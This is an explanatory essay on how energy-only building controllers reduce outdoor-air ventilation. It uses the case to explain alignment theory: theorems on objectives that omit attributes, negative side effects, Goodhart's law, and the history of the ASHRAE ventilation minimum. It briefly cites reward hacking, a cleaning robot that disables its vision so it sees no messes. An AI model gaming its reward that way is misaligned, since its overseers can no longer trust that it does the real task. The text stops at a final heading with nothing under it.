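# Energy-optimizing building controllers and the health outcomes they do not measure

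## How a building controller trades outdoor air against energy

A building controller is software that sets a building's fans, dampers, valves and temperatures. One of its settings is how far to open the outdoor-air damper, a row of adjustable blades in the duct that leads in from outside. A wider opening brings in more outdoor air, which dilutes whatever people and furniture give off, including viruses. In an office on a cold day, say 2 °C outside and 22 °C inside, the heating system then has to use energy to warm that air. If the controller's only goal is to save energy, the best setting is the smallest opening its limits allow. The occupants may then get more infections, take more sick days or think less clearly, and the building's sensors don't measure any of these effects.

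This is an everyday example of a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want. An optimizer can harm things people care about when its goal leaves them out. Buildings are convenient for studying this problem because two short equations cover most of the physics and researchers have measured some of the harm.

### Dampers, fans and recirculation

In a typical large office, a supply fan pushes air through filters and past heating or cooling coils to the rooms. Most of that air has already been in the building. A return duct carries air back from the rooms, part of it leaves through an exhaust damper, and the rest mixes with outdoor air and is recirculated. The outdoor, return and exhaust dampers move together, so more outdoor air means less recirculated air.

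The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, trains building operators to find waste in such systems. According to its *Building Re-Tuning Training Guide*, the minimum opening of the outdoor damper that meets the ventilation requirement is usually 10 to 20 percent. The guide advises holding the damper at that minimum whenever the outdoor temperature is below 40 °F (about 4 °C), so that the coils do not freeze. On the cold day above, the amount of outdoor air therefore depends on the minimum someone has set.

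The damper's position is a poor guide to the flow. The same guide warns that the two often differ, especially at small openings, and offers a check based on temperatures:

outdoor-air fraction = (T_mixed − T_return) / (T_outdoor − T_return)

If the return air is at 22 °C, the outdoor air at 2 °C and the mixture at 18 °C, outdoor air makes up 20 percent of the mixture. Most building systems probably do not compute this fraction, according to the guide, so even the quantity of outdoor air often goes unmeasured.

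The relevant figure for occupants is the outdoor air rate, the flow of outdoor air supplied to a room per person, measured in litres per second (L/s). One L/s is about 2.1 cubic feet per minute (cfm), the American unit. The rate equals the total supply airflow times the fraction of it that is outdoor air, divided by the number of people, so a controller can lower the rate by slowing the fan without moving the damper.

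Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning control for co-optimizing energy consumption, thermal comfort...*, modelled a test office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory with a floor area of 56 square metres, a volume of about 272 cubic metres and six occupants. Offices typically get about 0.6 cfm of supply air per square foot, according to a rule of thumb in PNNL's *Re-tuning Measure Guide* (2023), which is roughly 28 L/s per person in this room. An outdoor-air fraction of 35 percent would then give each person 10 L/s of outdoor air, and 9 percent would give 2.5 L/s.

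Another common unit is air changes per hour, the volume of outdoor air that enters in an hour divided by the volume of the room. At 10 L/s for each of six people, the test office gets 216 cubic metres an hour, or 0.8 air changes. After one full air change, about 37 percent of the original air is still in a well-mixed room. If three of the six people go home and the airflow stays the same, the outdoor air per person doubles but the air changes per hour do not change.

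### What the outdoor air costs to heat

A litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams, and warming one gram of air by one kelvin (a difference of one degree Celsius) takes about one joule. Each litre therefore needs 1.2 joules per kelvin, and a steady flow needs a heating power of

P = 1.2 × Q × ΔT watts,

where Q is the flow of outdoor air in L/s and ΔT is the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures in kelvin. At 10 L/s per person and a 20 K difference, P is 240 W per person. At 2.5 L/s, close to the 5 cfm that the American ventilation standard accepted between 1973 and 1989, it is 60 W. Moving from the higher rate to the lower one saves 180 W per person, or about 1.4 kilowatt-hours over an eight-hour day.

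The heating system does not have to supply all of the 240 W, because people, lights and equipment also heat the building. Guo and colleagues assume that each occupant gives off 120 W of heat, and at full load the lights and equipment in their test office add about 220 W per person. In mild weather that heat can warm the incoming air. On a cold day much of it leaks out through the walls and windows, and the heating system has to make up the difference. The formula also leaves out moisture, so it understates the energy needed in a humid summer, when the cooling coil has to condense water out of the outdoor air as well as cool it.

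Building operators act on this arithmetic. In "Reduce Minimum Outdoor Air", a measure in PNNL's 2023 guide, the operator estimates the outdoor airflow, compares it with the current American standard and cuts the excess. For offices, the standard requires 5 cfm per person plus 0.06 cfm per square foot, or about 5 L/s per person in the six-person test office. The savings are modest. PNNL projects an average of 2.4 percent in the federal buildings where the measure applies, about one in eight of those it looked at, and reports 3.3 percent of whole-building energy across three building types. The standard is the only part of the procedure that protects the occupants, because the energy calculation gives no reason to stop cutting at that level.

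### Carbon dioxide as a measure of ventilation

People exhale carbon dioxide (CO2) at a fairly steady rate, so its concentration indoors carries information about how much outdoor air they are getting. Once the concentration has settled, ventilation removes CO2 exactly as fast as people add it. That gives the steady-state balance, which *Estimating ventilation rates in rooms with varying occupancy levels* takes over from earlier work by Persily and de Jonge:

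Q = G / (C_in − C_out)

Q is the outdoor air rate per person and G is the rate at which one person produces CO2, both in L/s. C_in is the steady indoor CO2 concentration and C_out is the outdoor one, both as fractions of the air by volume, so 1,000 parts per million (ppm) is written as 0.001. Guo and colleagues use 0.0052 L/s for G and about 450 ppm for C_out. With their values and a 20 K temperature difference, the two equations give the following results for the six-person office.

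| Outdoor air rate (L/s per person) | Heating power (W per person) | Steady CO2 (ppm) | Air changes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 970 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 120 | 1,490 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 60 | 2,530 | 0.2 |

Heating power falls linearly as the damper reduces outdoor airflow, but the concentration rises faster and faster. Cutting the flow from 10 to 5 L/s saves 120 W per person and adds 520 ppm. Cutting it from 5 to 2.5 L/s saves another 60 W but adds 1,040 ppm. The same pattern holds for any pollutant that the room emits at a constant rate and that only ventilation removes. Each additional watt saved therefore adds more pollutant than the one before, but an objective that contains only energy weights every watt equally.

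The balance holds only when occupancy and ventilation are steady and the CO2 has had time to level off. At 2.5 L/s per person, the test office would take many hours to reach that point. Four hours after six people walked in, the CO2 would be near 1,590 ppm, and putting that number into the formula would give about 4.6 L/s per person, almost double the true rate. ASHRAE (2025), the professional society of heating and cooling engineers that writes the American ventilation standard, warns of this error in its position document on indoor CO2.

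The document also describes the familiar 1,000 ppm threshold as "at best an indicator of outdoor air ventilation rate per person", corresponding to about 8 L/s. The threshold was originally based on how strongly people notice each other's body odour. (The values in the table give about 9.5 L/s, because the result depends on assumptions about the outdoor air and people's breathing.) Many pollutants do not depend on how many people are in the room. Building materials emit formaldehyde even when the building is empty, and smoke comes in from outside.

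CO2 is an even less direct measure of infection risk. Everyone exhales CO2, but the amount of virus in a room depends on who is ill and what they are doing. Filters also remove infectious particles from the air but leave the CO2, which is why an ASHRAE policy brief advises against using CO2 as a direct indicator of infection risk. A room with good filters and 1,400 ppm of CO2 may well be safer than one with poor filters and 900 ppm. CO2 sensors do provide an inexpensive warning that outdoor air per person has dropped, which generally means that other pollutants from indoor sources are building up as well.

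### Economizers, heat recovery and filters

Whether saving energy conflicts with bringing in outdoor air depends on the weather. Offices full of people and computers often need cooling even when it is cool outside, and outdoor air can then replace the chiller. An economizer is a set of dampers and controls for doing this. When the building needs cooling and the outdoor air is cooler than the return air, the economizer opens the outdoor damper beyond its minimum, fully if necessary, before the chiller starts. In such weather, the setting that uses the least energy also provides the most ventilation. PNNL estimates the saving at 3.5 percent of whole-building energy where the economizer had previously been locked out altogether.

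Guo and colleagues trained a controller that opened the damper for free cooling when the outdoor air was cool and dry. When the air was hot or humid, it opened the damper only enough to keep CO2 at an acceptable level. The difference came from the energy needed to condition outdoor air, not from any change in the occupants' health. A building can therefore look generously ventilated in April and be stuffy in January and July under the same objective.

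More outdoor air can also harm health when that air is polluted. Wildfire smoke carries PM2.5, particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres that reach deep into the lungs, and an open economizer brings the smoke indoors. ASHRAE (2024) added an Outdoor Air Pollution Mode to Guideline 36, its guideline on control sequences. The mode disables the economizer in such conditions but maintains the required minimum of outdoor air.

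Heat recovery attacks the cost directly. A heat exchanger, often a slowly turning wheel, passes heat from the outgoing air to the incoming air. If it recovers a fraction η of the difference, the heating power becomes

P = 1.2 × Q × ΔT × (1 − η).

A heat exchanger with 73 percent efficiency, the figure in a worked example from The Engineering ToolBox, an online reference for engineers, cuts the 240 W for 10 L/s per person to 65 W, nearly the same as for 2.5 L/s without heat recovery. But the exchanger costs money and the fans have to push air through it, so a good deal of the trade moves from daily operation to the choice of what equipment to buy.

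Filters ease the trade-off between outdoor air and energy only for particles. The main filter in Guo and colleagues' model catches just 26 percent of PM2.5 on each pass, so recirculated air still contains particles. Their room also has a portable air purifier, which draws 42 W and delivers 181 L/s of particle-free air. Shared among six people, that is 30 L/s each for 7 W, compared with 240 W for 10 L/s of outdoor air on the cold day. The purifier therefore reduces exposure to smoke or airborne virus with far less energy than outdoor air would need. It does not remove CO2, and purifiers of this kind remove few of the gases that people and furniture give off. With the purifier available, outdoor PM2.5 had little influence on how the trained controller set the damper.

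### Objectives, constraints and what they leave out

An objective is the quantity that engineers build a controller to minimize or maximize, such as kilowatt-hours per day. A constraint is a limit that the controller must always respect, such as Guo and colleagues' rule that the damper stay at least 20 percent open during working hours. They limit CO2 less strictly, with a weighted penalty, which adds violations to the objective at a chosen weight. The controller incurs a fixed penalty for every time step at 1,000 ppm or more and none below that, so lowering CO2 from 990 ppm to 600 ppm improves the objective only if the extra outdoor air also saves energy.

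CO2 is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that matters more. It stands in for outdoor air, which in turn stands in for health. Infections, sick days and clear thinking are omitted variables, meaning that they appear in neither the objective nor the constraints. If pursuing the objective changes one of them, that change is a side effect.

Two control methods recur in this field. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the building to plan ahead, applies the first step of the plan, then measures and plans again. Guo and colleagues tested a version that planned one hour ahead and updated the plan every 15 minutes. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, usually in a simulated building first. Guo and colleagues trained their RL controller for about two and a half days. If the price of electricity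 changes, an engineer can enter the new price directly into an MPC controller, whereas an RL controller needs retraining. With either method, a person must specify the goal.

The objectives given to building controllers often cover only energy and temperature. Guo and colleagues tabulate 15 earlier reinforcement learning projects in buildings, and ten of them have no air-quality term. None of the ten lists the outdoor damper among the things it controls, and many only adjust a thermostat, so the omission is less serious than it sounds. But three of them set the speed of the supply fan or the pressure in the ducts, and either can change how much outdoor air reaches a room.

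## Why an optimizer can run down what its objective leaves out

An optimizer can run down something its objective omits when protecting that thing would worsen the result the objective measures. For example, supplying outdoor air on a cold day increases the energy use that a building controller is set to minimize. Without such a conflict, the omission does not necessarily cause harm. AI safety researchers have proved theorems about this problem, but the theorems apply only under specific conditions.

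### King Midas, a vase and incomplete contracts

Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If the objective gives a variable no weight of its own, but moving that variable in one direction helps the objective even slightly, the system keeps moving it until it reaches some outside limit. Russell compared the result to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

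*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that an optimizer can disturb what its objective leaves out even when its target is an ordinary value, such as exactly 15 widgets. Suppose the objective is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The expected score is then minus the variance of v, minus the squared distance between its average and 15. Once the average is right, the system can improve its score only by making output steadier, which may require more and more control over whatever causes it to fluctuate. A building controller's temperature setpoint is a target of this type. Cold outdoor air disturbs the room temperature, so a controller scored on squared deviations from 22 °C might restrict ventilation even if energy were free.

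*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists "negative side effects" as one of five practical research problems. In its example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot may be able to damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and walls. An objective that covers one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so pursuing even a tiny gain on the task can cause a major disruption. The paper separates this problem from reward hacking, in which a system games the objective itself, like a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no messes. Closing a damper to save energy is not reward hacking, because the controller really does save energy.

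Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be negative on average, because the present state of the world may already reflect what people prefer. That argument only partly applies to ventilation. Someone chose the present outdoor air rate, but perhaps when fuel was cheaper or the office had more people, so lowering it somewhat could be an improvement.

Designers leave outcomes out of an objective for ordinary reasons. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract. Economists expect contracts to be incomplete because covering every eventuality is costly or impossible, and because some information arrives only later. The parties may also plan to renegotiate or rely on a third party to fill the gaps. A building controller's objective is incomplete for similar reasons. If someone catches influenza in a meeting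 room and falls ill at home two days later, the engineer who wrote the objective had no number to put in for that infection.

### The model and its first theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a small mathematical model of the problem. A person who cannot change the world directly has a robot do it, where "robot" stands for any AI system. A list of L numbers, called attributes, describes the state of the world. The model has these parts:

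- The person's utility U rises with every one of the L attributes.
- The robot's objective rises with J of them, where J is less than L, and ignores the others.
- A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so it works like a budget. Once the budget is used up, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound b_i.

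The robot changes the state gradually, always within the budget, and eventually pushes its objective as high as it can go.

For an office on a cold day, there could be two attributes (L = 2), money saved on heating and the occupants' health, with only the money in the objective (J = 1). The constraint is physical, since warming more outdoor air raises the heating bill. The lower bound on health is the occupants' health with the damper at its minimum.

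If the state settles at a final point, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lower bound there (Theorem 1).

The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the robot had reached its optimum with one omitted attribute still above its lower bound. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that the robot could use to increase an attribute in the objective. That would raise the objective, so the robot could not have been at its optimum. In the office, as long as the damper is open wider than its minimum, closing it further saves some energy.

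The proof does not depend on how the robot searches. A crude rule that reduced the damper opening by one percent a week would reach the same setting as a reinforcement learning controller, but more slowly.

Theorem 1 does not prove that anyone ends up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", because people who cared little enough about the omitted attribute might have chosen its minimum themselves. Whether the robot does harm depends on how much people lose as that attribute falls to its minimum.

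### An office with invented numbers

Suppose that supplying an office with outdoor air at q L/s per person has this cost, in dollars per person per day:

total cost = 0.02q + 1.2/q

The first term is energy and the second is health. Both numbers are invented, although 0.02 is close to the cost of heating the air for eight hours at a 20 K temperature difference and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while 1.2 has no such basis. Dividing by q gives the health term the same shape as the CO2 balance, and so assumes that harm is proportional to the concentration of something the occupants give off.

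| Outdoor air rate (L/s per person) | Energy cost | Health cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 7.7 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

The total cost is lowest at q = √(1.2/0.02), or about 7.7 L/s, where the two costs are equal. A controller that counts only energy, starting at 10 L/s with a minimum of 2.5 L/s, will lower q to the minimum. The energy cost, which appears on the utility bill, falls by 75 percent, but the health cost quadruples and the total rises from 0.32 to 0.53.

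As the controller lowers the ventilation rate, the combined cost of energy and health falls until the rate reaches 7.7 L/s, then rises, returning to its starting value at 6 L/s and continuing to climb below that. The energy bill doesn't show this reversal, because each L/s removed saves the same two cents. The health cost added by each reduction grows, from about one cent when the rate goes from 10 to 9 L/s to about 14 cents when it goes from 3.5 to 2.5 L/s.

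If the health cost were only 0.1/q, the total would be lowest at about 2.2 L/s, which is below the floor. The energy-only controller would then pick the best setting available. This is the harmless case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had in mind.

### How large the loss can become

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states at least as good as u must be compact, which here means that it includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, any change to the world, taken far enough, must lead to a state that is impossible or bad.

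If the condition holds, optimizing any objective that omits an attribute drives utility to or below any given level, provided the lower bound on the omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how to construct a counterexample, in which the robot follows a path that raises an incomplete objective as far as possible while utility keeps returning to some fixed level or better.

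The proof that the condition is sufficient uses the same exchange. Among all possible states with utility of at least u, one gives the objective its highest value, because the set of these states is compact. From that state, if the lower bound permits, the robot can still reduce the omitted attribute and use what this frees to increase an attribute that the objective contains. This raises the objective above its value in any state with utility of at least u, so a robot that keeps improving its objective must move to a state with utility below u.

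The invented office meets the condition. The total cost under the energy-only controller can exceed any given amount if the ventilation floor is set low enough. It reaches 5 dollars a day at a floor of about 0.24 L/s.

The condition fails if each additional unit of A always takes away one unit of B and people value the two equally at every level. A robot that maximizes A then drives B down forever, but the total value stays the same. The damage in Theorem 2 comes from trades that get worse as they go on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through the "sensitivity" of an attribute, which is the utility people gain from a little more of it divided by the budget that it uses. Under some further technical conditions, compactness follows if the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as people get more of it and eventually shrinks toward zero. Further gains in the objective are then worth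 less and less, while the sacrifices they require matter at least as much as before.

### Including everything, and stopping early

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting every attribute into the objective may not be enough. The paper addresses an objection from Neth (2026) that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only objectives that omit some attributes entirely, although an objective can also respond to all of them in too simple a way. It finds that a harmful objective of this second kind exists exactly when some Pareto-optimal state is bad enough. A state is Pareto-optimal if improving one attribute always makes another worse. On a cold day every outdoor air rate in the office is Pareto-optimal, including 2.5 L/s, so some weighting of energy against health leads to that rate, such as one that gives health a tenth of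 its true weight.

They also study a check on how often an AI system's values disagree with people's. In a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, misjudging a single state can be enough to cause a catastrophe. In their example, a railway junction has two switches and therefore four states. People assign a value of 0 to the state in which both trains turn and crash. The system agrees with them about the other three states but assigns the crash a value of 1, so a powerful optimizer would choose the crash. These results show that a bad objective can pass the check, but not how likely an engineer or a training process is to produce one. Theorem 2, by contrast, covers every objective that omits an attribute.

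Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify in advance to make an objective safe. They note that most of the reward hacking in earlier research was benign and that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they have found it. Their worry is about very capable systems with too many possible failures to list. They prove a lower bound of the form

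bits needed ≥ D / p,

where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome. D grows with the gap between acceptable performance and what comes of optimizing an arbitrary objective. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least a million times D bits of information about what people want, because the objective has to rank a vast number of outcomes in case the better ones turn out to be unattainable.

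The basic bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. An extension allows perfect generalization within groups of outcomes but none between them. The basic assumption doesn't hold for ventilation rates. Someone who knows the health effect at 5.0 L/s can closely estimate it at 5.1 L/s, and one curve covers the damper's whole range. The office is dangerous because nobody included that curve in the controller's objective. The harm doesn't require a very capable system, since a technician can also close a damper by hand.

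Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They limit how hard the system optimizes by penalizing it for moving away from baseline behaviour. Under a mild condition, some objective and some degree of optimization then improve on that baseline, however little information about people's preferences the objective contains. This holds in the office, where stopping anywhere between 10 and 6 L/s is better than the starting point. But an operator cannot tell from the theorem or the energy meter where to stop.

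Random error in a measure can also determine whether optimizing it harder helps. Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the measure equals the true goal plus an error. The outcome depends on which of the two has the heavier tail, meaning the greater share of extreme values. If the true goal does, selecting higher scores keeps finding better cases. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, selection first becomes useless and can then become harmful.

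A company might rank a thousand buildings by energy use and copy the settings of the ten that use the least. It learns something useful if those ten save energy through efficient equipment, but if they save it by keeping outdoor-air dampers closed, copying their settings worsens the air in the other 990.

Data from existing buildings may not reveal the danger beforehand. Good maintenance could both lower energy bills and keep the air clean, in which case low bills and healthy occupants would go together across the company's buildings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that such a correlation does not show that maximizing the measure will maximize the goal, though not every measure becomes harmful under optimization. It recommends validating a measure under the interventions it will guide. In the office, this would mean closing the damper in some rooms and checking the health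 of the people in them.

### Economizers, heat recovery and the floor

The model assumes that all attributes draw on one budget, but this assumption fails when an economizer is cooling the building with outdoor air. Both terms of the invented cost then fall as q rises, and the occupants usually get cleaner air as a side effect. Amodei and colleagues allow for this: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." But the benefit can make the harm harder to notice, because an auditor who checked only the yearly average might approve a building that under-ventilates all winter, when influenza spreads most.

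Heat recovery reduces the energy needed to condition outdoor air, but an energy-only controller still lowers the ventilation rate as far as it can. With a heat exchanger that recovers 73 percent of the heat, and ignoring the extra fan power, the energy term in the example drops from 0.02q to 0.0054q. The best rate rises to about 15 L/s, for a total cost of 0.16. The energy-only controller still chooses 2.5 L/s, because lowering the rate still saves some energy, and the total cost there is 0.49. Optimizing for energy alone therefore adds 0.33 to the lowest possible total cost, compared with 0.22 without heat recovery.

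The loss may also be small enough to accept. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system optimizes only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first and then falls, which they present as a case of Theorem 2. The loss in this example is limited, however, because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would leave less of the 100 for revenue and engagement. If the objective is the sum of revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1 against a possible 20. Users who started below 14.1 would end up better off.

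In the office, the ventilation floor limits how far the controller can cut airflow. With a floor of 5 L/s, the energy-only controller halves the energy cost and raises the total by 6 percent, from 0.32 to 0.34. Some people might reasonably accept that, especially if they doubted the health estimate. With the same controller and objective, the total rises by 66 percent at a floor of 2.5 L/s and nearly quadruples at 1 L/s. The lower bounds in the theorem are fixed, but a building's floor is a number someone wrote into a standard or a settings menu, and people who want to save energy can lower it.

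## The American ventilation minimum of 5 cfm per person, 1973 to 1989

American engineers lowered minimum ventilation rates in the 1970s without any optimizing software. In 1975, ASHRAE published an energy standard that directed designers to the smallest outdoor air rates in its 1973 ventilation standard. The lowest was 5 cfm (about 2.5 L/s) per person. ASHRAE kept that minimum until 1989, when it raised it to 15 cfm per person.

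### How the minimum became the design rate

John Janssen, a retired Honeywell engineer, was vice-chairman of the committee that wrote the 1981 edition of the ventilation standard and chaired the one that wrote the 1989 edition, so his account is an insider's and partly a defence of the 1989 decision. According to his *Ventilation for acceptable indoor air quality* (Janssen, 1989), the 1973 edition gave minimum and recommended rates for 140 room uses. The lowest minimum was 5 cfm per person, and most of the "clean" uses with that minimum had a recommended rate of 7 to 10 cfm. Other rooms had minimums as high as 30 cfm, and offices had a minimum of 15 and a recommended rate of 15 to 25.

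In spring 1973, as energy was becoming scarce, a conference of state building-code officials asked the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), a federal laboratory, for guidelines on saving energy in new buildings. The laboratory finished them in February 1974, shortly after the oil embargo, according to NIST's *Design and Evaluation Criteria for Energy Conservation in New Buildings*. ASHRAE's first energy standard followed in August 1975. All 50 states developed energy codes or regulations in the 1970s that drew on this standard, according to Clapper's *The room where it happens*.

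The energy standard and its 1980 revision both specified the minimum ventilation rates of 1973, according to the foreword to ASHRAE's 1989 standard, *Ventilation for Acceptable Indoor Air Quality*. This choice is understandable because the ventilation standard gave two acceptable rates for each room, and the lower one used less energy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts the same choice for any optimizer whose objective omits health, with the standard's minimum rate as the lower bound.

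Some buildings went below even that limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency's modelling study *Energy Cost and IAQ Performance of Ventilation Systems and Controls* (2000) reports that building staff quite often closed or sealed their outdoor air dampers during the energy crises of the 1970s and early 1980s.

In 1978 a new committee began a routine review of the ventilation standard. Janssen writes that one of its objectives was to justify the minimum rates. It found no technical data suggesting that 5 cfm was too little in a room without tobacco smoke or other significant sources of pollution, so it kept the figure. This put the burden of proof on anyone proposing a higher rate. A lack of data showing harm is weak evidence of safety when few people have looked for harm, and the odour and infection studies that later persuaded ASHRAE did not appear until the 1980s.

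At least one engineer or official objected. *Ventilation, health and energy consumption* (1979), a status report in ASHRAE's own journal, expressed serious concern that "arbitrary changes" to codes, proposed in the name of energy conservation, could endanger building occupants.

### What the 1981 standard changed

The 5 cfm figure had been in the standard since the first edition, which Persily (2016), in *Challenges in the Development of Ventilation and Indoor Air Quality Standards*, also dates to 1973. Later accounts often reduce this history to a single cut, and some attribute that cut to the 1981 standard. *The sick building syndrome*, a 2008 medical review, says that the oil embargo led designers to reduce ventilation to 5 cfm per person, which proved inadequate.

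The 1981 edition set two rates for most rooms, with a higher one where smoking was allowed. The minimum for offices, which had been 15 cfm per person in 1973, became 20 cfm with smoking and 5 cfm without. The popular story that the minimum fell to 5 cfm is therefore about right for smoke-free offices, but wrong for offices that allowed smoking and for rooms whose minimum had been 5 cfm all along.

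Designers soon found ways to use the lower rate where the committee had not intended it. If a third of the occupants smoked, some designers added a third of 20 to two thirds of 5 and supplied 10 cfm per person, although the committee meant everyone in the room to get 20. Developers who did not yet know their tenants could assume a smoke-free building, install smaller cooling equipment and then lease the space to a company that allowed smoking. Janssen describes both practices as misuse of the standard. A designer who wants to save money can use any ambiguity in a constraint to justify further cuts.

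The 1981 edition also offered an alternative, the air quality procedure, which set no outdoor air rate. Engineers could supply as little outdoor air as they liked if they showed that contaminants stayed below recommended limits. This encouraged efficient methods such as air cleaning, but it protected people only from contaminants that had a limit. Janssen concedes that the responsible authorities had not yet defined acceptable limits for many of them. The recommended limit for formaldehyde was also challenged, which was one reason ASHRAE began another review early, in January 1983.

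### Why the committee chose 15 cfm

The main new evidence came from researchers at Yale University and the Technical University of Denmark, who asked people to walk into occupied rooms and judge the odour. At 5 cfm per person, more than 20 percent of these visitors noticed unpleasant body odour. Janssen (1992) reports in *Working with ANSI/ASHRAE Standard 62-1989* that it took about 15 cfm per person for 80 percent to find the air acceptable, and that this result held across three groups of subjects.

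These experiments measured the reaction of someone coming in from clean air. People who have been in the room for a while stop noticing the smell. *Rationale for Ventilation Rate Requirements in ASHRAE Standard 62-1999* (2000) reviews the same field and reports that 5 cfm per person satisfies 80 percent of occupants who have adapted. So the case for tripling the minimum depended heavily on a decision to satisfy visitors, even though office workers adapt within the first few minutes of an eight-hour day.

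In another experiment Janssen mentions, occupants of a room at 1,600 ppm of CO2 (roughly 10 cfm per person) felt up to 2 °C warmer and found the air stuffier. The complaints did not appear at 1,000 ppm (about 15 cfm per person). This was also evidence about comfort, and the committee had only one large study of illness.

The committee also had a practical reason for choosing 15 cfm per person. It calculated that this rate would control the odour of a moderate amount of smoking, so it could abolish the two tiers that designers had been misusing. The 1989 edition set 15 cfm as the minimum and 20 cfm for offices.

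### The Army barracks

In a US Army study, Brundage, Scott and colleagues (1988) compared rates of respiratory disease with fever among recruits at four training centres over 47 months. Some recruits lived in barracks from the 1940s and 1950s, which had window and ceiling exhaust fans and let in a good deal of air through leaks. The others lived in barracks from the late 1970s and 1980s, which were designed to save energy and had air conditioning that recirculated 95 percent of the air.

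Recruits in the modern barracks had a 45 percent higher risk than those in the old barracks. Deseret News reported when the study came out that the risk was more than twice as high in some epidemics, and that the researchers estimated 2,663 fewer recruits would have needed hospital care if all of them had lived in old barracks. The study covered hundreds of thousands of recruits, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the higher risk. It is harder to determine which difference between the buildings caused it.

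Nobody directly measured how much outdoor air the barracks received. In 1989 Janssen took a stated supply of 36 cfm per person and assumed that outdoor air made up 5 percent of it in the modern barracks and 40 percent in the old ones, which gives 1.8 and 14.4 cfm. In 1992 he estimated from the buildings' construction that the modern barracks received 5 cfm or less and the old ones 15 or more. His later figure for the modern barracks could therefore be almost three times the earlier one. Both estimates put the old barracks close to the new minimum of 15 cfm, which made the study look like a direct test of the standard.

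By the first estimate, recruits in the old barracks got eight times as much outdoor air, yet those in the modern barracks fell ill only 1.45 times as often. The difference in illness should have been much larger if most infections had come through the barracks air and outdoor air had been the main means of removing the virus. But recruits also trained and ate together and could infect each other by touch, and virus particles settle and lose their infectivity whatever the ventilation rate.

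The modern barracks differed in more than their outdoor air rate. Recirculation can carry a virus from one room to the next, so it may spread disease apart from any effect of too little outdoor air. Room size and crowding may have differed too. The Army assigned units to buildings for its own reasons, and recruits in different units may have had different exposures before they arrived or during training.

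Another Army study found nearly the opposite ranking. Driggers (1989), in *A Study to Determine if a Difference Exists Among the Cumulative Incidence*, followed recruits who entered basic training at Fort Jackson, South Carolina, between January and March 1985. They lived in wooden barracks from the Second World War, "rolling pin" barracks from the early 1960s or modern "starship" barracks. Among men, hospital admissions for acute respiratory disease were highest in the wooden barracks, lower in the starships and lowest in the rolling pins, and all the differences were statistically significant. The order was the same among women, but the differences were not significant.

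Driggers's study covered one season at one base and counted only illnesses that required hospitalization, so it is much weaker than the study by Brundage and colleagues. Still, it shows that old, leaky barracks were not always healthier. Driggers also describes an earlier investigation at Fort Benning, Georgia, in late 1983, which found the opposite. The brigade in starship barracks had significantly more respiratory disease than the brigade in wartime-style buildings, and investigators suspected poor ventilation.

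A larger study at Fort Jackson found that the number of people in a room mattered more. *Association Between Barracks Type and Acute Respiratory Infection* (McKeown, Hébert and colleagues, 2011) followed 16,258 trainees. Those who slept in 60-person rooms had a higher risk of infection than those in 8-person rooms, but the risk was similar among large rooms with different heating and ventilation systems. McKeown and colleagues concluded that the trainees infected each other mainly by direct contact.

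That conclusion seems too strong. A smaller room also limits how many people share air with one sick trainee, so airborne spread could produce the same pattern. An older experiment divided barracks into cubicles for two or four men to reduce contact, but brought no consistent improvement over two seasons. That result led Lehane, Newberg and Beam, in *Environmental modifications for controlling acute respiratory disease*, to suspect airborne transmission as well as contact.

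Together, the barracks studies suggest that a building's design can affect how many of its occupants fall ill. They differ on which design is worse, and none of them isolates the outdoor air rate, so they cannot show that 15 cfm is safe and 5 cfm is not. The 1989 committee reasonably used the result of Brundage and colleagues to support a number that the odour experiments had already suggested. Janssen's 1992 statement that low ventilation rates "clearly" increase the spread of infection went beyond the evidence.

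### What the extra air cost

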